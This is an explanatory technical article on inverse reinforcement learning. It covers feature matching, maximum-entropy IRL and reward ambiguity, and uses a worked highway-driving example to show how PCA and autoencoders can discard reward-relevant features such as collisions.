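# Extracting reward features from demonstrations by dimension reduction and weighting them in inverse reinforcement learning

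## Learning a reward when nobody has listed the features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person or system, called the expert, is trying to achieve from recorded runs of its behaviour, called demonstrations. The output is a reward function, which gives high scores to situations the expert seeks and low scores to those it avoids. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many later methods also need someone to list the features, which are the quantities the expert might care about. If the list leaves out something the expert cares about, the usual performance guarantee fails, and if it is very long, the methods need more demonstrations.

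People turn to IRL because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often, among other things. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but could not state these trade-offs as numbers. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, tried a hand-written reward for a car merging onto a freeway, with +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 for one that widens the difference. This reward covers matching the traffic's speed but not merging at a safe distance behind one car without crowding the next, so the designer has to go back and adjust it.

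Copying the expert's actions directly would avoid rewards altogether, but copied behavior generalizes poorly to new situations. In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection and would not know what to do at one the expert never visited. A learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs would still apply there. Learning a reward also works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps application that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

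### A driver as a decision process

In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a car drives on a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The state is the car's lane and the positions of the other cars at one moment. The five actions are steering to any of the three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

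The agent receives a reward at every step, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the full process and searches for the policy with the highest value. IRL takes demonstrations in place of the reward function and searches for a reward that the expert could plausibly have been maximising.

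Some restriction on the reward is necessary, since a highway has an enormous number of states. The usual one is linearity. Each feature φᵢ(s) turns the state s into a number between 0 and 1, each has a weight wᵢ, positive for something the driver seeks and negative for something the driver avoids, and the reward is the weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

Abbeel and Ng used fifteen features. Five indicated which lane the car was in, counting each roadside as a lane. The other ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths in one direction to two in the other, with zero meaning a collision.

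### Why matching the features is enough

Linearity has a convenient consequence. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π, E for the average over the runs it produces, and sₜ for the state at step t. Then

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The second step substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves the weights outside the average because they are constant over time. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations. Each entry is the discounted total of one feature that the policy collects on average. For a lane feature, this is the share of time spent in the lane, up to a constant factor. The policy affects the value only through μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are.

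The expert's feature expectations, μ(E), are computed directly from the demonstrations by summing the discounted features along each run and averaging over the runs. For one of the two-minute simulator drives, in which the driver was told to avoid collisions and favour the right, the values were about 60% for the right lane, 20% for the middle, 13% for the left, 7% for off the road on the right, and zero for collisions.

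Suppose now that a learner finds some policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, with distance measured in the 2-norm (the square root of the summed squares). For any weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖₂ ≤ 1·ε = ε

The learner therefore loses at most ε in value under the expert's true weights, even though nobody knows them. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1 (a 1-norm bound). This implies the 2-norm bound and also keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Gammelli and colleagues assume only the 2-norm bound, which is enough for the inequality.

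So a learner can do nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without learning what that reward is. This is enough if the goal is to build a car that drives acceptably, but the learned reward may not show what the driver cares about.

### The margin procedure

Abbeel and Ng's method for reaching such a policy alternates between guessing weights and computing the best policy for the guess.

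1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ(E) ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every earlier policy πⱼ.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise run ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward w·φ(s) to get a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

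Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert as one class and all the learner's policies as the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop as one component building a classifier to distinguish the expert from every imitation so far, while another searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. The loop ends when no allowed weights separate the expert from the learner's policies by more than ε.

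The algorithm returns a set of policies. For every admissible weight vector, at least one policy in the set comes within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer could inspect the policies and pick one, or a computer could find the mixture of them whose feature expectations lie closest to the expert's. In a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run, with the mixture's probabilities, and follows it throughout. They also gave a simpler version of the algorithm that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric projection, and it converged slightly faster on a test grid.

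In the highway experiment, Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles and ran thirty iterations per style. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in every case, including a style whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The weights also looked sensible, with −0.077 on collisions for the careful driver and +0.234 for the one aiming at other cars. But there was no true reward to compare them with, because people had simply driven in a certain style, and Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection. The result is therefore evidence about imitation, but little evidence about whether the weights were right. They noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

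### Maximum-entropy IRL

When the expert is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies can match the demonstrated feature expectations, and the margin procedure has no principled way to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes this criticism and proposes assigning a probability to each path, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. Among the distributions over paths whose average feature totals equal the demonstrated ones, the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out. This distribution adds no preference between paths beyond what the match requires.

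When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form. With f(path) for the sum of the feature vectors along a path,

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(path)) over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. (The original adds up features without discounting; the textbook version puts the discount factor back in.) When outcomes are random, as they are on a highway full of other drivers, Ziebart and colleagues multiply this expression by the transition probabilities along the path. They call that an approximation, and it relies on the randomness having only a limited effect on behaviour.

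Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The logarithm of a path's probability is w·f(path) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) with respect to the weights is the average feature total under the model. The gradient of the average log-probability L(w) is therefore a difference of two familiar quantities:

∇L(w) = (average feature totals in the demonstrations) − (average feature totals under the current weights)

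Suppose the driver spends 60% of the time in the right lane and the current weights imply 40%. The right-lane entry of the gradient is then positive, so the next step raises that weight. When all the features match, the gradient is zero and the guarantee derived above applies.

The second term is hard to compute directly because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by using two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the horizon and computes, for each state and action, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths that can follow. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass begins at the starting state and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to every state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives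 the model's feature totals. When each action has a deterministic outcome, the problem is convex, so following the gradient leads to the best weights rather than a worse local solution.

The test used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxis, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model used 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Given the start and end of a trip held back from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven. The figure was 75.3% for maximum margin planning, a 2006 method related to the margin procedure, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the margin method is modest, and the fastest-route result shows that travel time alone explains much of a taxi driver's choice of route.

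Both families are still standard material. Gammelli and colleagues teach the 2004 margin procedure, then maximum margin planning, then maximum entropy. They motivate maximum margin planning with the case of a suboptimal expert. There may then be no weights under which the expert beats every alternative, and the 2004 optimisation can return all-zero weights with a margin of zero. Maximum margin planning lets the expert lose some comparisons, with a penalty. Their textbook introduces maximum-entropy IRL as producing a distribution over reward functions, which could mislead a newcomer. The distribution in its equations, as in the 2008 original, is over paths, and the fit yields a single weight vector.

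### Many rewards, one behaviour

Many reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, a problem called reward ambiguity. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the best policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust describe a less obvious case, in which one chooses any function h of the state and adds to the reward γ times the expected h of the next state, minus the h of the present one. Over a run these additions cancel except for the starting state's h, which no policy can influence, so behaviour stays the same. But two such rewards can recommend different actions if the transition probabilities change, for example on a different highway. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose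 among the candidates. They preferred rewards that put the expert's action well ahead of the next best one, and among those, rewards that are small and mostly zero. The later margin and maximum-entropy criteria also select a reward without showing that it is the true one. Theorists have found conditions that narrow the range of candidates, such as seeing the same person act in two sufficiently different environments.

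### Unknown features and too many features

Everything so far assumes that the true reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces it exactly. Suppose instead that the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is whatever the features cannot express. A policy that matches the expert's features within ε can still differ from the expert in the discounted total of e. For any policy that total lies between plus and minus max|e|/(1 − γ), so the loss can reach

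ε + 2·max|e| / (1 − γ)

Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, and it is when e is small, but max|e| is not small when the residual is something the driver cares about strongly. Their fifteen features include nothing about cars in neighbouring lanes, so no setting of the fifteen weights can express a driver's hatred of passing alongside lorries. A learner could match all fifteen feature totals while repeatedly passing close to lorries. More demonstrations would not remove this error, because they only improve the estimates of those fifteen totals. Arora and Doshi count this problem of unknown features among the central difficulties of IRL, because accuracy depends on features that cover every aspect of the expert's preferences and distinguish those aspects from one another.

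The natural reaction is to list everything. Taken to the limit, with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a linear reward can represent any reward at all, as Abbeel and Ng note. That cures the missing feature and creates the case of too many features, where the cost is data. For k features and a permitted failure probability δ, their theorem asks for

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

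demonstrations. Put the tolerance ε at a tenth of the largest total that a single feature can reach, and δ at 5%. Fifteen features then call for about 19,000 demonstrations, and 150 features for about 261,000. These are worst-case numbers that suffice, not numbers anyone needs in practice; the highway experiment made do with one drive per style. The upper bound on the number of iterations grows with k in much the same way, and each iteration contains a full reinforcement-learning problem.

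An experiment by Abbeel and Ng supports the direction of this effect, if not its size. They divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square blocks, gave each block a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and used one feature per block. When they told the algorithm beforehand which blocks carried rewards, and so which features mattered, but not how large the rewards were, it needed fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance.

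The effect of a long feature list depends on the method. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in estimated feature totals depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. Part of the contrast with the formula above comes from using different norms. The logarithm governs the worst error in any single feature, whereas the margin procedure requires the combined error over all k features to be small, which introduces the factor k. A long list is therefore less harmful than the 2004 theorem suggests, particularly with a penalty that pushes useless weights towards zero.

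Surplus features not only require more data but also make the reward more ambiguous. Rawat and Rust describe using few reward parameters as a common way to limit ambiguity, and each surplus feature adds a parameter. The problem is clearest when two features rise and fall together in the demonstrations, because weight can shift from one to the other with hardly any change in predicted behaviour. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network removes the need for a list of features, but Arora and Doshi observe that the network typically has far more parameters and needs more data to fit them.

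In practice the two problems tend to occur together. A recording of highway driving contains many raw measurements, which are quantities read directly from the state, such as the speed and position of each nearby car. There are too many to weight one by one, and the driver may be responding to a combination of them rather than to any single one. Abbeel and Ng ended their 2004 paper by calling for automatic ways to construct and select features. In 2010, Chen, Qian, Fan, Jin and Zhu proposed one such method and tried it on simulated highway driving. It has four steps: compress, rate, fit and test.

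Compressing, or dimension reduction, replaces the many raw measurements with a few abstract features that a computer calculates from the demonstrations, without anyone naming them beforehand. Rating gives each abstract feature a non-negative number for how much it matters, while the sign of the feature's weight shows whether the driver seeks or avoids it. Fitting then runs a procedure such as the two above, with the ratings built into the reward. Testing checks whether these steps produce a better reward, and a direct test requires a simulation in which someone has specified the true reward.

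## Compressing demonstrations with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the rows of a table of measurements differ most, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to the first, and so on until no difference is left. Keeping only the first few directions turns a long row of raw measurements into a short row of abstract features. PCA is the simplest method for the compression step in *Modified reward function on abstract features in inverse reinforcement learning* (Chen, Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2010). It requires only the recordings, with no labels or model of the road.

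Each abstract feature is a weighted sum of recorded columns. If the log leaves out vehicle type, no calculation on it can produce a feature for passing close to lorries. At best, the speed column will serve as a proxy, because lorries tend to be slow. Chen and colleagues offered their method for features that are "unknown or numerous", but PCA can find unknown features only if they are combinations of known measurements.

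### What a row stands for

PCA describes how rows differ, so the result depends on what each row represents. The most direct choice is one row per visited state. An hour of driving logged ten times a second gives 36,000 rows, which is plenty for stable estimates, although neighbouring rows are nearly identical. However, much of the variation from one moment to the next comes from the traffic, which opens and closes the gap ahead regardless of what the driver wants.

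Using one row per demonstrated policy, containing the policy's feature expectations for the raw measurements, fits IRL best because a policy's value under a linear reward depends only on these expectations. But this gives few rows, and after centring, n rows vary in at most n − 1 directions. The five driving styles that Abbeel and Ng recorded could therefore yield at most four abstract features, and these would be rather unreliable. Chen and colleagues describe extracting features from "human-demonstrated policies", which suggests this choice, though the phrase could also refer to the states that the policies visited.

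A row can also hold changes between successive states. Vernaza and Bagnell (2012), in *Efficient high-dimensional maximum entropy modeling via symmetric partition functions*, used motion capture of a person doing four exercises, with three coordinates for each of 41 body markers, or 123 numbers per moment. They projected these numbers onto two directions, using a method they call effectively similar to PCA on the velocities. Using velocities removes fixed differences in posture and keeps the movement. They then divided the plane into rectangular cells, took the time spent in each cell as a feature, and fitted a maximum-entropy model. The reward can take any shape over the plane, at the resolution of the cells, even though the projection is linear.

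Compression also made Vernaza and Bagnell's fit computable. The normalising sum Z(w) in maximum-entropy IRL runs over all paths, which makes it infeasible to compute in 123 dimensions. They proved that if the features depend only on a projection onto d directions, d + 1 numbers are enough to look up Z for any starting point. In their case, these are the two coordinates in the plane and the distance from it. The fitted models could be used to distinguish the exercises. One held-out recording began in a pose that suggested the wrong exercise, and the method switched to the right label as more of the movement came in, while a logistic-regression classifier did not. This is evidence that two directions can preserve what distinguishes four exercises, which is easier than preserving what the person was trying to achieve.

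*DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from language, represents each example task as a row containing its embedding vector, a list of numbers that encodes the task. It compresses these rows with PCA, then uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL to learn how the compressed vectors determine a cost function. Rows can also represent people's preferences between language-model answers.

A designer can find the directions from the totals of a few policies and use them as features of individual states. This works because projection is linear, so projecting a policy's totals gives the same answer as projecting each state and then summing.

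### From the table to the features

Write X for the table, with n rows and p columns of raw measurements.

1. Subtract each column's average from that column. Without this step the first direction mostly points towards the average row, which describes what the rows have in common.
2. Divide each column by its standard deviation, or decide not to.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and an off-diagonal entry is positive when two columns rise and fall together. Many programs divide by n − 1, which changes every variance by the same factor.
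4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v of length 1 for which Cv = λv, and sort them by λ, the eigenvalue.
5. Choose how many to keep, say m.
6. Project. Abstract feature j of a state with (scaled) measurements x is φⱼ = vⱼ·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average row.

The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix. Maximising this variance while keeping the length of v at 1 leads to the equation Cv = λv, whose solutions are the eigenvectors of C. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ, so the first eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, is the direction of greatest variance. Each eigenvector's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues.

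IRL then fits one weight to each abstract feature. Subtracting x̄ only shifts the reward by a constant, which is harmless. The abstract features are uncorrelated over the table, so the fit no longer has to divide weight arbitrarily between two columns that always move together, though this holds only for the recorded behaviour and not for other policies. To interpret the result, one can compute Vw, where V has the kept eigenvectors as its columns and w holds the fitted weights. This gives the implied weight on every scaled measurement.

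The choice of whether to scale the columns in step 2 can decide the outcome. *Seven confluence principles*, a comparison of methods for assigning charges to atoms, shows that doubling one variable changes PCA on the covariance matrix but not PCA on the correlation matrix (the covariance matrix of standardised columns). *Simplifying multidimensional fermentation dataset analysis and visualization* gives the usual rule of thumb, which is to use raw data when all columns share a unit and to scale them when the units or the variances differ widely. A highway log mixes seconds, metres and counts, so the rule favours scaling. However, scaling also gives a column of sensor noise the same variance as a column of real decisions.

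For step 5 the common practice is to keep enough components to reach some share of the variance, often 90%, or to stop where the eigenvalues drop sharply. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* uses a single summary number, the effective dimensionality

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

which runs from 1, when one direction holds all the variance, to p, when all directions hold the same. Both criteria use the eigenvalues alone, and neither contains any information about the reward.

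### Four policies on a highway

Suppose we record four driving policies, each in different traffic, and take three raw measurements: time in the left lane, gap to the car ahead, and collisions. No policy produced a collision. After centring, the rows are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (−1, −2, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). Because the example is invented, we know the true weights: 1 on left-lane time, 1 on the gap and −10 on collisions.

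The squares in the first column add up to 10, as do those in the second, and the products of the two columns add up to 8. Dividing by four gives

C = [2.5, 2, 0; 2, 2.5, 0; 0, 0, 0]

with semicolons separating the rows. The eigenvalues are 4.5, 0.5 and 0. The first component is (1, 1, 0)/√2, which adds left-lane time and gap, and it holds 90% of the variance. The second is (1, −1, 0)/√2, their difference, with 10%. The third is the collision axis, with 0%. The effective dimensionality is 25/20.5, or about 1.2, so either criterion would let the designer keep a single abstract feature.

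| Policy | Left-lane time | Gap | Collisions | First component | Second component | True value, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.12 | −0.71 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2.12 | 0.71 | −3 |
| D | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2.12 | −0.71 | −3 |

The first component, multiplied by √2, exactly reproduces the true values of all four policies. In terms of the raw measurements, this reward has weights (1, 1, 0). The first two weights are correct, but the collision weight, which matters most, is wrongly zero. No check against the four recorded policies could reveal this error because none of them contains a collision.

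The first component also depends on the units of the columns. Recording the gap in tenths of a car length instead of car lengths makes the second column ten times as large. The first component then becomes about (0.08, 1.00, 0), which is almost pure gap, and accounts for 99.6% of the variance. Policies A and B, which are equally good, score about 10 and 20 on it. Standardising the columns restores the even mixture and the 90% share. It also makes the component easy to interpret because, as *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data* notes, multiplying an eigenvector of standardised data by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the correlation between the component and each original column. Here that correlation is 0.95 for both left-lane time and gap. But standardising can't help with collisions, because their standard deviation is zero and step 2 would divide zero by zero.

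### Variance and importance

PCA can discard a column's contribution to the reward even if the column varies. If the true weights were changed to (1, −1, 0), for a driver who likes the left lane and likes to sit close behind the car ahead, the whole reward would lie along the second component. A designer who kept only the first component, with its 90% of the variance, would lose all of the reward. Steps 1 to 6 don't prevent this, because the eigenvectors depend only on how the measurements vary.

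PCA can also discard the measurements that matter most to an expert, because it drops low-variance directions first. An expert who cares a great deal about something, and can control it, tends to hold it at its best value. Good drivers, for example, avoid collisions and stay on the road, so measurements of these behaviours vary little or not at all across their demonstrations. Measurements that the expert cannot control or does not care about are free to vary, so PCA can favour them over more important ones.

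A feature that is zero in every demonstration is still informative when compared with policies for which it is not zero. Abbeel and Ng's careful driver had no collisions, but the margin procedure still gave collisions a negative weight because it compared the driver with learner policies that did crash. PCA removes the constant column before that comparison takes place.

*Using PCA to Efficiently Represent State Spaces* (Curran, Brys and colleagues, 2015) reports a milder version of this problem in a Mario game. Curran and colleagues ran PCA on states from demonstrations and trained a reinforcement-learning program on the compressed states. The first few components mostly captured whether Mario could jump, whether he was on the ground and which way he was moving. The variables for enemies right next to him appeared only in the last few, although he loses 42 points for getting hurt and 512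 for dying. The paper describes the discarded data as "low variance, yet potentially important", and adds that a variable can vary a lot and still be useless.

Even so, averaged over 100 trials, the program learned faster with four of the nine components than with the full state, and reached a better score within the experiment. With fewer than four, it quickly settled on bad policies. These results support compression, but they transfer only partly to IRL. The state also contained the position of the closest enemy, so a single nearby enemy still showed up in another variable. The program also received the game's true score at every step, including the penalty for dying. In IRL, the learned reward consists only of the kept features, so discarding the same components would remove the penalty.

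### Adding behaviour that is not expert

Since the experts never crash, one remedy is to add drivers who do. Adding four policies to the table, each with average left-lane time, an average gap and two collisions, changes the eigenvalues to 2.25, 1 and 0.25, or 64%, 29% and 7% of the variance. The collision axis is now the second component, so a designer who keeps two components keeps all the information needed to compute the reward with weights (1, 1, −10).

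The remedy works only if the extra drivers behave badly enough. If they average half a collision each, the collision axis ranks last again, with 2.4% of the variance, and keeping two components drops it. Bad drivers also differ from good ones in ways that do not matter, such as weaving within the lane, and the variance from those differences can push useful features out of the few components kept. Keeping only the direction that separates the two groups' averages does not solve this either, because those averages differ only in collisions, so that direction would miss left-lane time and gap.

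A more flexible approach is to build the contrast into the training of the features. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains two encoders, which are neural networks that turn a state into a short vector. One encoder represents the physical conditions, such as friction, and the other represents the goal. Training pulls together the vectors of expert states that share a condition (or a goal) and a stage of the task, and pushes them away from the vectors of states the learner visits at the same stage. The reward for a state measures how closely its vectors align with the average expert vectors for that stage. As in the margin procedure, the learner supplies the non-expert behaviour, and it supplies new examples as it improves.

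On four simulated control benchmarks, the method reached the highest normalised return of those compared, and it also did better on simulated assistive-robotics tasks. However, the environment must label every state with its conditions, goal and stage, and the designer needs a few expert states from the new setting. Return measures how well the resulting policy performs, so it is only indirect evidence that the encoders picked out what the expert wants. Contrast picks up whatever the expert does differently, including habits. If every expert in the data indicates twice before changing lanes and no learner does, the contrast will pick that up too.

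People can also supply the missing variation on purpose. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) cite Vernaza and Bagnell's projection as one way to get features from demonstrations, but object that demonstrations are meant to teach the reward, not the features. They ask instead for feature traces, in which a person leads the robot from a state where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. To teach a robot arm not to carry a cup over a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop, a position that a good demonstration would never include, and moves it away. Each trace also yields many comparisons, because every earlier state should score at least as high on the feature as every later one. A trace of twenty states gives 190 ordered pairs.

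Using traces from experts on a real robot arm, Bobu and colleagues learned features that closely resembled the intended ones. The learned rewards generalised better than those of a neural network trained on the raw state in most comparisons, though results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. The method requires someone to know which feature is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this problem. When a person pushes the arm off its path, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the correction and requests traces if the fit is poor. On the highway, a passenger grabbing the wheel before a collision would be such a correction, and it might not be explained by either left-lane time or gap.

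### How much a projection can cost

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyzes what a learner can lose when it has only a linear projection of the true features. The true reward is w*·φ(s), where w* has length 1, but the learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix. For PCA without scaling, the rows of A are the kept eigenvectors. Two policies can then have the same projected features even if their true features differ in the dropped directions, which form the kernel of A.

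Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the dropped directions. It is 0 if those directions carry no reward and 1 if they carry all of it. Now let a teacher follow policy π_T and a learner π_L, and suppose the learner matches the teacher's abstract features to within ε, so that ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε. Their first theorem then bounds the difference in true value:

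|w*·μ(π_T) − w*·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

Here diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. For unscaled PCA, σ(A) is 1 because the eigenvectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

The proof separates the difference between the two policies into a kept part and a dropped part. The kept part is shorter than ε/σ(A) and, as in the earlier guarantee for matching features, changes the value by less than that length. The dropped part can be as long as the diameter, and each unit of it can change the value by up to ρ. More demonstrations or a closer match shrink only the ε/σ(A) term.

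In the highway example the true weights scaled to length 1 are (1, 1, −10)/√102. With two components kept, the only dropped direction is the collision axis, so

ρ = 10/√102 ≈ 0.99

The maximum is 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Keeping only the first component gives the same figure, because the second has no effect on the reward. The bound is also attainable here. A policy with the same left-lane time and gap as policy A but three collisions has the same abstract features as A. Its true value is 30 lower in the original units, exactly the difference the risk term gives for two policies that far apart.

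A plane chosen at random would have done better, with an average risk of 0.5 over all planes in three dimensions. PCA does worse than chance here because it leaves out the one axis that matters, along which the cautious expert's demonstrations vary little. With the four crashing drivers in the table and two components kept, the risk falls to 0. It also falls to 0 if the designer keeps the first component and adds the collision count as an ordinary named feature. That is the easiest remedy, and it requires only that somebody suspects collisions matter.

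Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a corridor of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the two best cells. Exactly one other deterministic policy spends the same discounted time in the middle cell, and it goes left and alternates between the two worst. A learner that exactly matches the optimal teacher's time in the middle cell can therefore behave as badly as possible. A teacher who instead alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour gets less reward but improves the learner's worst case.

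Typical results are better. In a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random projections of every size from 1 to 100. Performance varied less as the risk fell, which supports the measure, but many learners did well even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their own bound overly conservative. Learners also did better when future rewards counted for more, because they then only needed to find some good cell eventually. These results offer only limited reassurance about PCA, because a random projection, unlike PCA, has no tendency to drop what the expert avoids.

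The paper also proposes a remedy: a teacher adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the risk most. This worked better than adding features at random. In small grids with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the first feature chosen was usually one of those cells. But the calculation uses w*, which is what IRL is trying to find. A human teacher who cannot compute ρ can still follow the idea roughly by naming things that must not go wrong.

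### Kernel PCA and autoencoders

Haug and colleagues' bound covers linear projections, but a nonlinear method might keep some of what PCA loses. PCA can only form weighted sums of columns. A driver who prefers the middle lane wants the lane number to be neither low nor high, and no single weight on the lane number can express that. Kernel PCA can produce features that do. It replaces the covariance matrix with an n-by-n table of similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between the recorded rows, centres the table and takes its eigenvectors. An abstract feature of a new state x is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the recorded rows, Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), plus a constant. Using the dot product as the similarity gives ordinary PCA, while using the squared dot product amounts to PCA on all squares and products of the measurements. The table grows with the square of the number of rows, so an hour of driving at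 36,000 rows needs about 1.3 billion entries.

Kernel PCA does not solve the problem of the missing collisions. Every recorded row has a zero in the collision column, so in a similarity built from dot products, a new state's collision count is multiplied by zero and has no effect. The popular Gaussian similarity, exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2s²), where s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, does respond to collisions, because c collisions multiply all of a state's similarities by exp(−c²/2s²). As c grows, every abstract feature moves towards a fixed value, but it would approach the same value for a state that differed greatly from the recordings in a harmless way, such as having an unusually long gap. The features reflect a collision only as a departure from the recordings, so a weight that penalises collisions will also penalise harmless departures.

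An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder reduces a state to a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt states resemble the recorded ones. If both networks are linear and the error is the squared difference, the best encoder keeps the same directions as PCA. Nonlinear networks can follow curves, as kernel PCA does, and they handle large data sets better than kernel PCA. But if the demonstrations contain no collisions, the decoder can output zero for the collision column without using the encoder's output. The encoder's weights on that column stay at their random starting values, because the adjustment to a weight is proportional to its input, which is always zero. The encoder's response to the first real collision is therefore largely random.

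Like PCA, an encoder can discard measurements that vary only a little, because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. In camera images, the same problem affects small objects. They cover few pixels, so an encoder can omit them with little increase in error, even if the expert relies on them.

Autoencoders can still be useful when the training data are more varied. Gui and colleagues describe an earlier method, TraIRL, that trains a variational autoencoder (one whose encoder outputs a probability distribution) on several tasks at once and learns a reward on the shared encoding. Training on several tasks helps because something that stays constant in one task may vary in another. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) combines a variational autoencoder with other training tasks, including predicting which action led from one state to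 the next. An encoder can do well at that task using only the agent's own movement, so the autoencoder is included to retain other aspects of the state. The method learns its reward from preferences between demonstrations, so some demonstrations are worse than others. If the worse ones include the mistakes that matter, the encoder can learn from examples of them.

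## Compressing with knowledge of the expert's decisions and the environment

If an expert has many chances to crash but never does, that is evidence that the expert prefers not to crash. PCA cannot use this evidence because its table contains only the states the expert reached. A method can use it if it also uses the actions available to the expert and where they would have led, or experience from other tasks.

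### How far lossless compression goes

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour, so a designer can remove them. Klein and colleagues do this in *Reducing the dimentionality of the reward space* by mapping the reward space into a lower-dimensional subset, without loss of generality for any Markov decision process. Their three experiments with existing IRL methods showed both promise and shortcomings.

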